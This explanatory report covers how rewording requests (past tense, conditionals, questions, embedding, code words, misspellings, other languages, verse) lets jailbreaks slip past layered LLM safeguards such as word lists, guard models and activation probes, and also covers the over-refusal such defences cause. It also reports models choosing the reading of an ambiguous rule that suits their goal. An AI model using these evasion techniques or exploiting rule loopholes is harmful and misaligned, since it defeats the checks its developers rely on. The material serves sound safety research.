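# Combined linguistic evasion of language-model safeguards: how changes of grammar and wording compound, and how layered defences respond

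## How safeguards read a request

Companies that offer large language models to the public add safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to keep the models from helping with serious harm, such as weapons-making or attacks on computer systems. Nearly all safeguards classify text as allowed or disallowed, whether it is what a user has typed or what the model is about to answer. People can phrase the same request in many ways, and a safeguard that stops the plainest version may let another through. A jailbreak is an input that draws out an answer the safeguards exist to prevent. This report covers jailbreaks that change a request's grammar, its vocabulary, or both.

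Developers rarely rely on a single mechanism. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes how the major AI laboratories have converged on safeguards spread across the model, the application around it and the monitoring of its use. Separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The safeguard stack is the set of all mechanisms between a user's request and a harmful answer, and each mechanism is a layer. Many of the strongest stacks are proprietary, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the developers' documents.

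### A library chatbot with three filters

A toy case makes the layers easier to follow. A public library runs a chatbot that talks to readers about its books. One of the books is a detective novel about a stolen painting, and the chatbot must not reveal the ending, which is that the gardener took it. The chatbot's model knows the whole plot and will answer any question that reaches it, so the library has put three layers around it:

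- A word list, which blocks any message containing "ending", "spoiler", "thief" or "stole".
- A small classifier, which the library has trained on a few hundred direct questions about the ending ("Who stole the painting?") and a few hundred ordinary enquiries about loans and opening hours. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the library blocks everything above 0.5.
- A check on the answer, which looks at the chatbot's reply alone and withholds it if one sentence contains both "gardener" and a word for theft or guilt.

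### From the keyboard to the account file

Commercial stacks have more layers than the library's, and the order varies, but a request often meets a pattern filter first. The filter compares the request's characters with a list of words or with regular expressions, which are formulas describing strings of characters, and returns a match or no match. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that such tools are fast and give consistent verdicts but miss problems that depend on nuance or context. The library's word list has this weakness, since it blocks a request for "a romance with a happy ending" but passes "Whom does the detective arrest?"

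The next safeguard is the guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts or answers as allowed or disallowed. Software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the guard model processes it. The simplest guard model is a general-purpose model with a written instruction. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) prints one such instruction in full. It tells the model to return 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. A request on a topic with both peaceful and dangerous uses counts as harmful if a detailed answer could meaningfully help someone do harm, even when the user presents it as curiosity. Other developers train a model specially for the job, as Google did with ShieldGemma and Meta with Llama Guard. This takes more work at the start, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that it can cost less per message than prompting a general model. If the guard model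 returns a probability, the developer has to choose the probability at which blocking begins.

A message that passes the guard model reaches the answering model, which receives the tokens of the conversation so far together with the developer's instructions. Its only verdict is the text it produces, which may be a full answer, a partial one or a refusal. Its tendency to decline harmful requests, called trained refusal, comes from a late stage of training in which the model imitates examples of good refusals and is rewarded for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that these methods change surface behaviour but leave the capability in place, so a model that declines a direct request may still comply when someone rephrases it, breaks it into steps or sets it in another context.

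Trained refusal has improved a good deal this year, at least on the developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to do badly. The set was also static, so the attacks did not adapt to the defences they met, and the test measured the model with its other production layers switched off.

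While the answering model works, each token gives rise to activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input instead of the text. In the simplest version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out before refining it, the estimated probability of harm at token position *t* is

p(t) = σ(Wᵀψ(t) + b)

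Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at that position, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the Anthropic team averages the quantity in brackets over a window of neighbouring tokens. Otherwise, one token with an unusually high activation could cause a harmless answer to be flagged.

Probes are attractive mainly because they reuse computation that the answering model performs anyway, whereas a guard model needs a separate model call. On ToxicChat, a dataset for detecting toxic messages to chatbots, *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports a slightly higher F1 score for a probe (84.5) than for a standalone classifier (82.2). F1 combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. However, developers have to retrain probes for each model,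 because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how probes, which it calls activation classifiers, act on a live answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check examines the content, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

An output check that receives only the answer can miss what the answer reveals. If a reader asks the library chatbot "Was it the gardener?" and it replies "Yes," the library's answer check finds neither of its trigger words and lets the reply through. Anthropic's earlier system had a similar limitation, since one classifier examined the prompt and another examined the answer by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt and then uses it to judge the growing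 answer, a batch of tokens at a time. They compared the two designs by red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to make a system fail so that its developer can repair it. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, roughly half the rate. The new design's rate is based on only two findings, and the two systems guarded different models, though the team doubts that this difference affected the comparison much.

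The exchange classifier also needed about 50% more compute. Developers limit this extra compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. In one of Anthropic's designs, about a tenth of traffic reached the second stage. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier decides only whether a conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model that reasons in writing places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk categories. On a deliberately difficult test set, this monitor flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

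Account review comes last, sometimes long after the model has answered. It uses a record of behaviour across conversations to make decisions mainly about the user rather than any single message. OpenAI may add monitoring to an account, move it to a stricter configuration, or suspend or ban it, in some cases after a person has looked at the record. People judge ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and giving them access to private conversations creates other problems. The review also affects the earlier layers, because the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

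Layered safeguards help most when their layers fail on different messages. OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers to reduce the chance of co-failure, in which two layers miss the same input.

### Form and meaning

The form of a message is its characters, their order, and the tokens that software makes from them. Its meaning, for a safeguard's purposes, is what the writer is trying to get. Messages with different wording can seek the same thing. "Who stole the painting?" and "Whom does the detective arrest?" have almost no words in common, but answering either would spoil the novel equally. The same question can also serve different purposes. "Who stole the painting?" is a request for a spoiler when it comes from a reader on page ten, but routine work when it comes from a librarian writing a plot summary for the staff.

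Researchers have long disputed whether a system that learns from text can get from form to meaning. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it cannot. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and follows the messages of two people on land. They concluded that however long it listens, it never learns what the messages mean, because it never observes the world the two are talking about. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) puts this concern in probabilistic terms and applies it to what speakers intend. It concludes that systems trained on forms without their context acquire "provably impoverished representations of intended meaning".

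*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) had already put limits on the octopus argument. The proof works if "meaning" refers to a relation between language and a reality outside it, but that is only one of several definitions in use. The proof also doesn't justify strong predictions about models that are trained further on another task, such as producing labels. Guard models are trained this way, so the argument does not prove that they must fail. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) takes a more practical approach, presenting the same meaning to a model in different forms and checking whether its answers agree. If they disagree, the model depends on form. Tests of evasion apply much the same method to safeguards.

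Safeguards face the same difficulty whichever side of the dispute is right. The word filter receives characters, the guard model receives tokens, the probe receives activations computed from tokens, and the account reviewer receives a longer stretch of text along with some facts about the account. No layer receives the writer's intention directly, so each has to infer it from form, using whatever link between form and harm its designers wrote down or its training examples contained. Context makes this inference easier. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can.

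The inference can go wrong in the library's classifier because its training examples of forbidden messages were all direct questions. The classifier may have learned to detect a wish to know the ending, or short questions that begin with "who" and mention the painting. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the library cannot tell from that data which one the classifier learned.

### Changes to a request, and two things that resemble them

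A transformation is a change to the form of a request, intended to preserve its meaning. A grammatical change is a transformation of sentence structure, such as changing the tense, mood or voice, or embedding one clause in another. For example, the library's standard question can become "I wonder whether the detective had worked out who stole the painting", which no longer resembles the direct questions in the classifier's training set, though "stole" still matches the word list. Lexical camouflage is a transformation of wording that hides what a request is about, using euphemism, code words or altered spelling. "Who made the canvas vanish?" avoids the words on the list but is still a direct question.

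Composition is the use of two or more transformations on the same message, as in "I wonder whether the detective had worked out who made the canvas vanish." The composed message departs from the familiar pattern in more than one respect. Sending two separate questions with one transformation each is not composition, because the sender gets two attempts to pass the filters but each message departs from the pattern in only one respect.

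A transformation meant to preserve a request's meaning can fail to do so. A disguise heavy enough to confuse the safeguards may also confuse the model that answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with two attacks that broke requests into fragments and also disguised the answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The team was more worried by the gap between the two results than reassured by the losses, because the gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

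Splitting a request over several turns is a different technique from disguising it, although people often group the two. Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, *Explained*, distinguishes between hiding a request behind coded language or odd spelling and approaching it gradually through ordinary questions. For example, a reader might ask the library chatbot whether each character is innocent, one character per message. Each question is plainly worded, and only together do the answers reveal the ending. The natural remedy is a layer that receives the whole conversation, but it may not help against a single message in unfamiliar grammar.

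In prompt injection, the hostile instructions arrive in outside content, such as a web page or an email that the model handles for a user, so the user may be the victim rather than the person who wrote them. If the library chatbot looked up reviews of the novel and one review contained an instruction to print the last chapter, a reader who had asked only for the reviews would get the ending. Usage of the term varies. OpenAI calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions.

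### Counting failures

Attack success rate is the share of test requests for which an attack obtains a disallowed answer, as judged by a stated grader. A false refusal is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or a model declines. Both rates matter because a chatbot that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Suppose the library tries 100 disguised requests for the ending and 300 ordinary enquiries. The chatbot gives the ending away 12 times and blocks 9 of the enquiries, so the attack success rate is 12% and the false-refusal rate is 3%. The library then adds "end" to its word list. The attack success rate falls to 7%, but the filter also matches "end" inside "weekend" and blocks questions about weekend opening hours, which raises false refusals to 24 in 300, or 8%.

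More attempts also give an attacker a better chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, about 72%. Real attempts are seldom independent, so this figure is only illustrative. In its multi-turn tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget.

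Published results show the same trade-off as the library's. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra with its safeguards on biological requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1%. Answers that fall short of a refusal vary a good deal in how much help they give, so the remaining 17.1% of the first group is not an attack success rate, and severity needs a separate rating. Anthropic also reports harmless-response and over-refusal rates together for Claude Opus 5.

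Some developers instead report the share of all production exchanges that their system refuses. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05%, down from 0.38% for the previous system. Because this rate covers all traffic and may include refusals that were correct, it cannot be compared with a false-refusal rate from a test of borderline harmless questions.

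## What changes of grammar do to a safeguard

A grammatical change can leave most of a request's words in place and still change whether a safeguard blocks it. The library's word list blocks "Who stole the painting?" because it contains "stole". But people usually discuss novels in the present tense, and "Who steals the painting?" matches nothing on the list. The library's small classifier would probably still block this version because it is a short question that begins with "who". The word list blocks the passive "By whom was the painting stolen?", since "stolen" contains "stole", but the classifier may not recognise the word order. The chatbot's model can answer both questions because the text it learned from contained questions in every grammatical form.

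### Tense, mood and voice

Tense places an event in time. Mood signals what a sentence is for, such as giving a command, asking a question or supposing something. Voice determines whether the grammatical subject performs the action or undergoes it.

The first substantial research on grammar and safeguards concerned tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. They counted an attack as successful if any version produced an unsafe answer. With GPT-4 as the grader, success rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, then a leading model, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. Repeated attempts explain only part of the GPT-4o result, since a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. Under a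 second grader that required specific harmful detail, the 88% fell to 65%.

Questions about the future worked less well, with 61% success on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. The second idea is somewhat plausible, because a person who asks how something was done may want history. The rewording can therefore change the meaning a little, and the percentages may overstate how useful some of the "unsafe" answers are. The researchers noticed this with OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, where success reached 84% and 78% respectively, but many of the answers were generic or left out details that an attacker would need.

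The o1 models also had input filters, which blocked 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. Changing the tense therefore weakened a separate layer as well as trained refusal, although the researchers had no access to the filters and could not tell why. Output checks may have a similar weakness, because the grammar of an answer can vary too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a test for this weakness, which paraphrases an answer, keeps the paraphrases that a judge model confirms as equivalent, and checks whether the guard model gives them all the same label.

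The 2024 experiment could not show that tense was responsible, because its rewriting also turned commands into questions. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the two changes. They took the same 100 harmful commands and rewrote each in seven other forms: questions in the present, past and future, a passive question, a statement, a conditional, and a version that turns verbs into nouns ("stole" becomes "the theft of"). They tried each request ten times on each model. The conditional had the highest success rate on all 16 models. Compared with the plain command, it raised attack success by at least 15 percentage points (on Tulu-3 70B) and as many as 71 (on Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three of the eight model families the increase was greater for the larger model.

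Allowing ten tries makes the gap look larger than it would to a user who tries once. On Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model the team used for its internal analysis, the gap was 60 points over ten tries but 24 points when the model gave one deterministic answer. The automatic grader probably made the gap look slightly smaller. When the researchers checked 120 responses by hand, they disagreed with the grader on ten, and in nine of those it had recorded a refusal where they saw compliance.

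These results show that the problem persists in models released after 2024. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, measured past-tense success rates of 28% to 51% on four open models from 2024 before attempting a repair. The sixteen models in *Mood Matters* include Gemma-3, Olmo-3 and Apertus, which date from 2025, but all sixteen are open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. There appear to be no published results by grammatical form for the leading closed models of 2026, and OpenAI's overall jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Astra don't separate one form from another.

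### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model that answers a reworded harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The difference affects how to fix the failure, because in the second case a probe of the model's activations might still flag requests that its refusal training misses.

Klerings and colleagues tested this with a simple probe. They averaged a model's activations over each prompt, found the typical activations for harmful and harmless commands, and classified new prompts by which they resembled more. Although the probe was built only from commands, it was about as accurate on the other seven grammatical forms as on commands, at around 70%. That is modest for a two-way choice, though the harmless prompts were designed to resemble the harmful ones. The result is better evidence that the signal of harm survives changes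 of grammar than that the signal is strong enough to build a safeguard on.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) also separates the two steps. Activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the prompt is harmful, while activations at the formatting tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. Removing those formatting tokens, without changing the instructions, lowered Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9%.

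Klerings and colleagues looked for what influences the refusal step using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features. In Gemma-2 2B they found a feature that responds to imperative verbs. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful non-imperative request it had previously answered, whereas amplifying randomly chosen features turned only about 18% of those answers into refusals. Amplifying the imperative feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the previously answered harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

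Suppressing the same feature had much less effect. It removed 23% of refusals to harmful commands, but only 8% became harmful answers, and the rest became innocuous replies. Most refusals survived without the feature, so the paper's conclusion that syntax is a necessary condition for refusal is too strong. A better fit for the data is that harmful content and a commanding form both push the model towards refusal, and that it refuses borderline requests only when both are present.

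Park and colleagues looked for the source of the tense problem elsewhere in the network. They compared cases in which the past tense changed a model's response with cases in which it did not. A small set of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, appeared only in the cases where the response changed. Switching those heads off lowered attack success by 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for randomly chosen heads. Most of the vulnerability remained, so these heads are only part of the cause.

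### Where the link between grammar and refusal comes from

The main explanation is that a model learns which sentence patterns go with refusal, much as the library's classifier may have learned to detect short "who" questions. The first stage of training includes every kind of sentence, but the later stage that teaches the model to refuse is far shorter and less varied. In three open datasets for this later stage, Klerings and colleagues found that 59% to 87% of user prompts ended in a command, depending on the dataset and the step of training, and 96% to 97% were in the active voice.

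To test whether the skew in the dataset caused the failure, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three ways. One run had no safety examples, one had safety examples written only as commands, and one had safety examples in mixed grammatical forms. The table gives the attack success rate over ten tries.

| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
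|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Question, present | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question, future | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, passive | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Verbs turned into nouns | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

The middle column roughly separates the effects of mood, tense and voice. Turning a command into a present-tense question raised the success rate from 0% to 38%. Putting that question in the past tense added 20 percentage points, and making it passive added 11. Safety examples in mixed forms removed most of these differences and barely changed the model's general abilities.

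The table also shows that with no safety examples, success was already 90% for conditionals and 38% for commands, so the grammar of the safety examples cannot be the whole cause. The mixed training also made the model worse at refusing plain commands. Klerings and colleagues think this happened because the mixed set contained fewer commands to refuse, while commands to obey still dominated the rest of the training data. Their experiment used only a tenth of the original data. It supports the proposed cause well, but they present it as a test of that cause rather than a finished repair.

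Models can also link sentence patterns to subject areas. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls a recurring sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense sentence "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share a template. A model that answers "France" to the nonsense sentence may be relying on the template or on a memorised association between Paris and France.

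To separate these possibilities, the team built a dataset of 21,606 simple facts in which each type of fact had its own template, and trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on it. They then tested the models with the original wording, with synonyms, antonyms or random words in the same pattern, and with paraphrases in a different pattern. With the familiar template for the subject, the models still completed 90% to 93% of the antonym versions with the original answer, even though antonyms reverse or destroy the meaning. When the team borrowed a template from another subject, accuracy on the original wording fell by 41 to 54 points. Accuracy with random words was always low, so a familiar pattern was not enough when the sentence made no sense.

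Results for finished models were less clear-cut. When classifying the sentiment of short messages reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% with templates it handled well to 48% with others, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on the dataset that supplied the templates.

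Neither study establishes why a model can answer a request in the new grammatical form but fails to refuse it, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer a hypothesis. Refusal training in English carries over to other languages fairly well, perhaps because the same idea has similar internal representations in both languages. The model has to distinguish past from present tense, so it needs different representations for them, and a refusal learned for one may not carry over to the other. The ability to answer does carry over because it comes from much broader training.

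### A request inside another clause

An embedded request, such as the earlier "I wonder whether the detective had worked out who stole the painting", mainly affects the library's classifier, because the sentence begins like a remark and the question comes late. The answering model can easily recover the request, because the embedded question keeps its words and their order, and people often ask for things indirectly.

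There is much less evidence on embedding than on tense or mood. Klerings and colleagues left out embedded clauses because, in their view, these mainly add context to an unchanged main clause. However, two of the forms they tested are similar to embedding. The statements were generated with instructions to make indirect requests, which can embed the request, and a conditional usually puts part of its content in a subordinate clause. Gemma-2 2B answered 2 of the 100 harmful statements and 24 of the 100 conditionals. If many of the statements did embed the request, then embedding alone had little effect on that model, and hypothetical framing is a more likely reason that it answered more of the conditionals.

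Shaib and colleagues tested how a model's refusals change when a harmful request is surrounded with sentence patterns from another kind of task. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests in their original form. When the researchers attached a sentence from a reasoning dataset that contains no refusals, the refusal rate fell as low as 2.5%. They attribute the drop to the learned link between syntax and subject.

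The experiment's controls weaken that reading. When synonyms replaced the words of the attached sentence but its pattern stayed the same, the refusal rate recovered to 35.7%. With antonyms or random words, it was about 20%. If the pattern alone caused the effect, these versions should have worked nearly as well as the original. The familiar wording seems to have mattered at least as much, and the attached sentence also gave the model a second task, which could have distracted it. The experiment also measured refusals, not attack success.

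*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) studies a related change, in which how-to requests become multiple-choice questions. Here too, the formats differ both in how far they restrict answers to listed options and in how much explanation they ask for. The paper acknowledges that its experiments do not isolate a single cause.

### Changes that make a model more cautious

Unfamiliar grammar does not always weaken a safeguard. In the same experiment by Shaib and colleagues, sentence patterns from a second dataset, which the paper labels as mathematics, raised the refusal rate in eight of ten combinations, in one case from about 40% to 78.5%. The rate fell in only the other two, although the paper describes these patterns as reducing refusals to a lesser degree.

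The clearest counterexample comes from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which contains 440 unsafe requests written as commands, ten on each of 44 topics, and 20 linguistic variants of each request. When the commands were rewritten as questions, six of the eight models tested fulfilled fewer of them, and the other two fulfilled 2 percentage points more. The largest decreases, of 8 to 13 points, were on Vicuna, OpenChat and Mistral, which had fulfilled between 35% and 68% of the plain commands. The other three decreases were one point each, or about four requests in 440, and could easily be noise.

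The remaining variants mostly change wording, language or encoding. Technical terms raised fulfilment on all eight models, by 8 to 19 points, and persuasive rewriting raised it by as much as 67 points. Encoding requests usually lowered it, but mainly because the models could not decode them and produced nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal. GPT-4o, the most capable of the eight, fulfilled more requests under two of the four encodings. A lower fulfilment rate can therefore mean that a model failed to understand the request rather than that it was cautious, though this is unlikely with an ordinary question.

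The question results conflict with those of Klerings and colleagues, who found that questions succeeded more often than commands. The number of tries does not explain the conflict, since Gemma-2 2B answered 11 of 100 harmful present-tense questions on a single try and none of the commands. The two studies used different models, requests and graders. The safest conclusion seems to be that the direction of the effect depends on the model and that developers have to measure it for each one.

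Grammar affects false refusals too. Among harmless requests that looked harmful, Gemma-2 2B refused 30% of the statements and 25% of the commands, but only 8% of the conditionals. The forms that best protected against harmful requests also blocked harmless ones most often. But commands did not cause refusals by themselves. When Klerings and colleagues gave three larger models 60 plainly ordinary commands, the models refused at most 1% of them.

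Training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense attacks. When refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attacks' success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 2%, attack success was 24% and false refusals were 6%. The repair by Park and colleagues had a similar side effect on Llama-3.1 8B. It cut past-tense attack success from 42% to 8%, but refusals on a test of difficult harmless prompts rose from 28.9% to 66.8%.

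### One sentence with two readings

The changes so far give one request several forms, whereas in true syntactic ambiguity a single string has two meanings because its words can group in two ways. In "The detective watched the gardener with the binoculars", the phrase "with the binoculars" can attach to "watched", so the detective is using them, or to "the gardener", so the gardener is carrying them. *Trick or Neat* (2025) calls these the high and low attachment readings, and notes that people generally prefer the high one when context does not settle the matter.

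Scope ambiguity arises when it is unclear how much of a sentence a word such as "not" or "every" governs. "The chatbot must not reveal every clue" can mean that it must reveal none of the clues or that it must hold back at least one. A librarian could easily write this sentence into a guard model's instructions, so ambiguity can enter a safeguard stack through the policy as well as through the request.

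Grammatical ambiguity does not affect a pattern filter, because the characters are the same under both readings. A more likely problem is that two language models interpret the same sentence differently. If the guard model's verdict matched a harmless reading and the answering model acted on a harmful one, the request would get through, even though both readings were grammatical. The answering model may be better at identifying the intended reading if it receives more of the conversation, because context and knowledge of the world usually settle what the writer meant.

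An ambiguous request could plausibly cause a safeguard to fail, but no published study appears to have isolated this effect. The experiments on tense, mood and embedding mostly restructure sentences and do not compare two readings of the same sentence. A proper test would compare an ambiguous request with two unambiguous versions in nearly the same words, one for each reading, and record which reading each layer used.

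The nearest evidence comes from Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They gave models a goal, such as minimising a client's tax, and a rule of the form "A and B or C" with no comma to show the grouping. Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs reversed, so always choosing the same grouping would gain nothing on average. Some of the stronger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B, tended to choose whichever grouping suited the goal. In a card-game version, the models could also identify the reading the other party intended, so misunderstanding does not explain their choice. The ambiguity in these tests served a goal in the model's own instructions, and none involved a user trying to get a disallowed request past a safeguard.

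## What changes of wording and style do to a safeguard

Lexical camouflage is older than chatbots. It developed on social media, where users find replacements for words that platforms ban. Researchers first studied it as a problem of content moderation, which means finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules.

### Banned words and their replacements

A ban on a word covers only the versions the platform anticipated. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) cites research on altered Instagram hashtags from as early as 2016. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) calls the problem self-compounding, because users coin new terms to get round the bans. Some users also post images that only members of their community understand, which a text filter cannot check.

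Researchers have built software to find the replacements. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) divides the work into two tasks. Detection takes a collection of posts and a list of target words, and ranks other words that people seem to be using instead. Identification estimates the probability that a candidate stands for each target word. Suppose readers on the library's online forum have started calling the theft in the detective novel "the redecoration". A detector might rank "redecoration" highly because it keeps appearing where one would expect "theft", and an identifier should then put most of the probability on "theft". This depends on having many posts that use the same replacement, which don't exist when someone invents a euphemism for a single message to a chatbot.

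People call this kind of writing algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes it as the reverse of ordinary cryptography. A cipher keeps other people from reading a message that machines can still process, whereas writers of algospeak want to reach a wide human audience and evade only the moderation software. Their reasons can be innocent. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use algospeak because excessive moderation suppresses their posts and threatens their income. A filter that treated every odd spelling as a sign of bad intent would penalise them too.

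A message to a chatbot is meant for the answering model, so its wording has to get past the safeguard and still be clear to that model. The difficulty depends on how much the safeguard and the model differ.

### What each kind of camouflage removes

Each kind of camouflage removes a property that some layer relies on. Euphemisms and code words replace the listed word. Altered spelling changes the familiar sequence of characters, and therefore of tokens. Translating the text, or mixing languages in one sentence, takes it out of the language of the safeguard's training examples. Verse and scholarly or literary prose depart from the familiar register, the style people normally use for a given purpose. The table shows how the library's three layers would probably handle one example of each.

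| Request | Property removed | Word list | Classifier | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who made the canvas vanish?" | Listed word | Passes it | Uncertain: "who" remains, "painting" does not | Works if the reply is plain |
| "Who st0le the painting?" | Familiar spelling | Passes it | Probably blocks it | Works |
| "Qui a volé le tableau ?" | Familiar language | Passes it | Probably passes it | Fails if the reply is in French |
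| "Sing, Muse, whose hand unhooked the frame" | Familiar register | Passes it | Probably passes it | Works if the reply is plain |

All four requests get past the word list, and adding words such as "vanish" would block more harmless enquiries. The classifier can still recognise the misspelled question because the rest of the sentence is familiar. The answer check is the most reliable because it ignores the question, but it fails when the reply is disguised too, for example if the chatbot answers in French or copies the reader's euphemism and writes "The gardener made it vanish."

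The line of verse avoids both the word "stole" and the usual form of a question. A change of register usually alters vocabulary as well as form, which makes experiments on verse and literary prose harder to interpret.

### Code words and altered spelling

Altered spellings easily evade a word list but seem to have little effect on a language model. Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19 and altered up to five of the most telling words in each, in seven different ways. They then asked seven models whether each sentence contained misinformation. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the sentences in which five words were misspelled. The team expected this because replacing letters with similar-looking characters follows common online conventions. Most of the models also had little difficulty with sound-alike spellings.

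Code words worked much better. GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the sentences that contained four of them. According to the team's fitted curve, it would miss half the sentences at 2.7 code words, compared with 4.4 words of ordinary paraphrase. However, an appendix gives 3.7 code words for the same model. The study is small, and it tested whether models recognise false claims rather than harmful requests. The ranking of spelling and code words is more likely to carry over to harmful requests than the exact thresholds are.

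A code word looks nothing like the word it replaces, so readers have to recover the meaning from context. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on the gaming platform, gives examples in which earlier messages, or the rest of a familiar phrase, make the original word obvious. A guard model that receives the whole conversation has the same clues, but a word list can't use them.

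### Other languages and scripts

Some harmful text gets past a word list without disguise because it contains no listed word. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) measured how often this happens in eleven languages, using published test sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. One group of sentences demeans people without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The other is harmless but resembles hate speech, for example by quoting it to object to it. The table gives the results for a word list and two guard models in four of the languages. The Hindi sentences are in Latin script.

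| Language | Word list: hate missed | Word list: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 52.7% | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 62.9% | 36.5% | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Arabic | 100% | 4.3% | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi (romanised) | 100% | 0% | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

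The English word list missed 60.7% of the hateful sentences and flagged 52.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers lengthened the list by keeping very common words they had previously removed, it missed fewer hateful sentences (45.7%) but flagged more harmless ones (70.2%). The word list matched nothing in romanised Hindi because its Hindi entries are in another script.

PolyGuard missed very little in English, but partly because it flagged so much. A fairer measure is the chance that a system scores a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On this measure PolyGuard reached 87% in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in romanised Hindi, although it was trained on both Arabic and Hindi. In the other nine languages, a smaller version of Qwen3Guard averaged 65% and the two larger guard models averaged 81%, but the larger models were barely better than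 the smaller one in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi. Better guard models can therefore widen the gap between languages.

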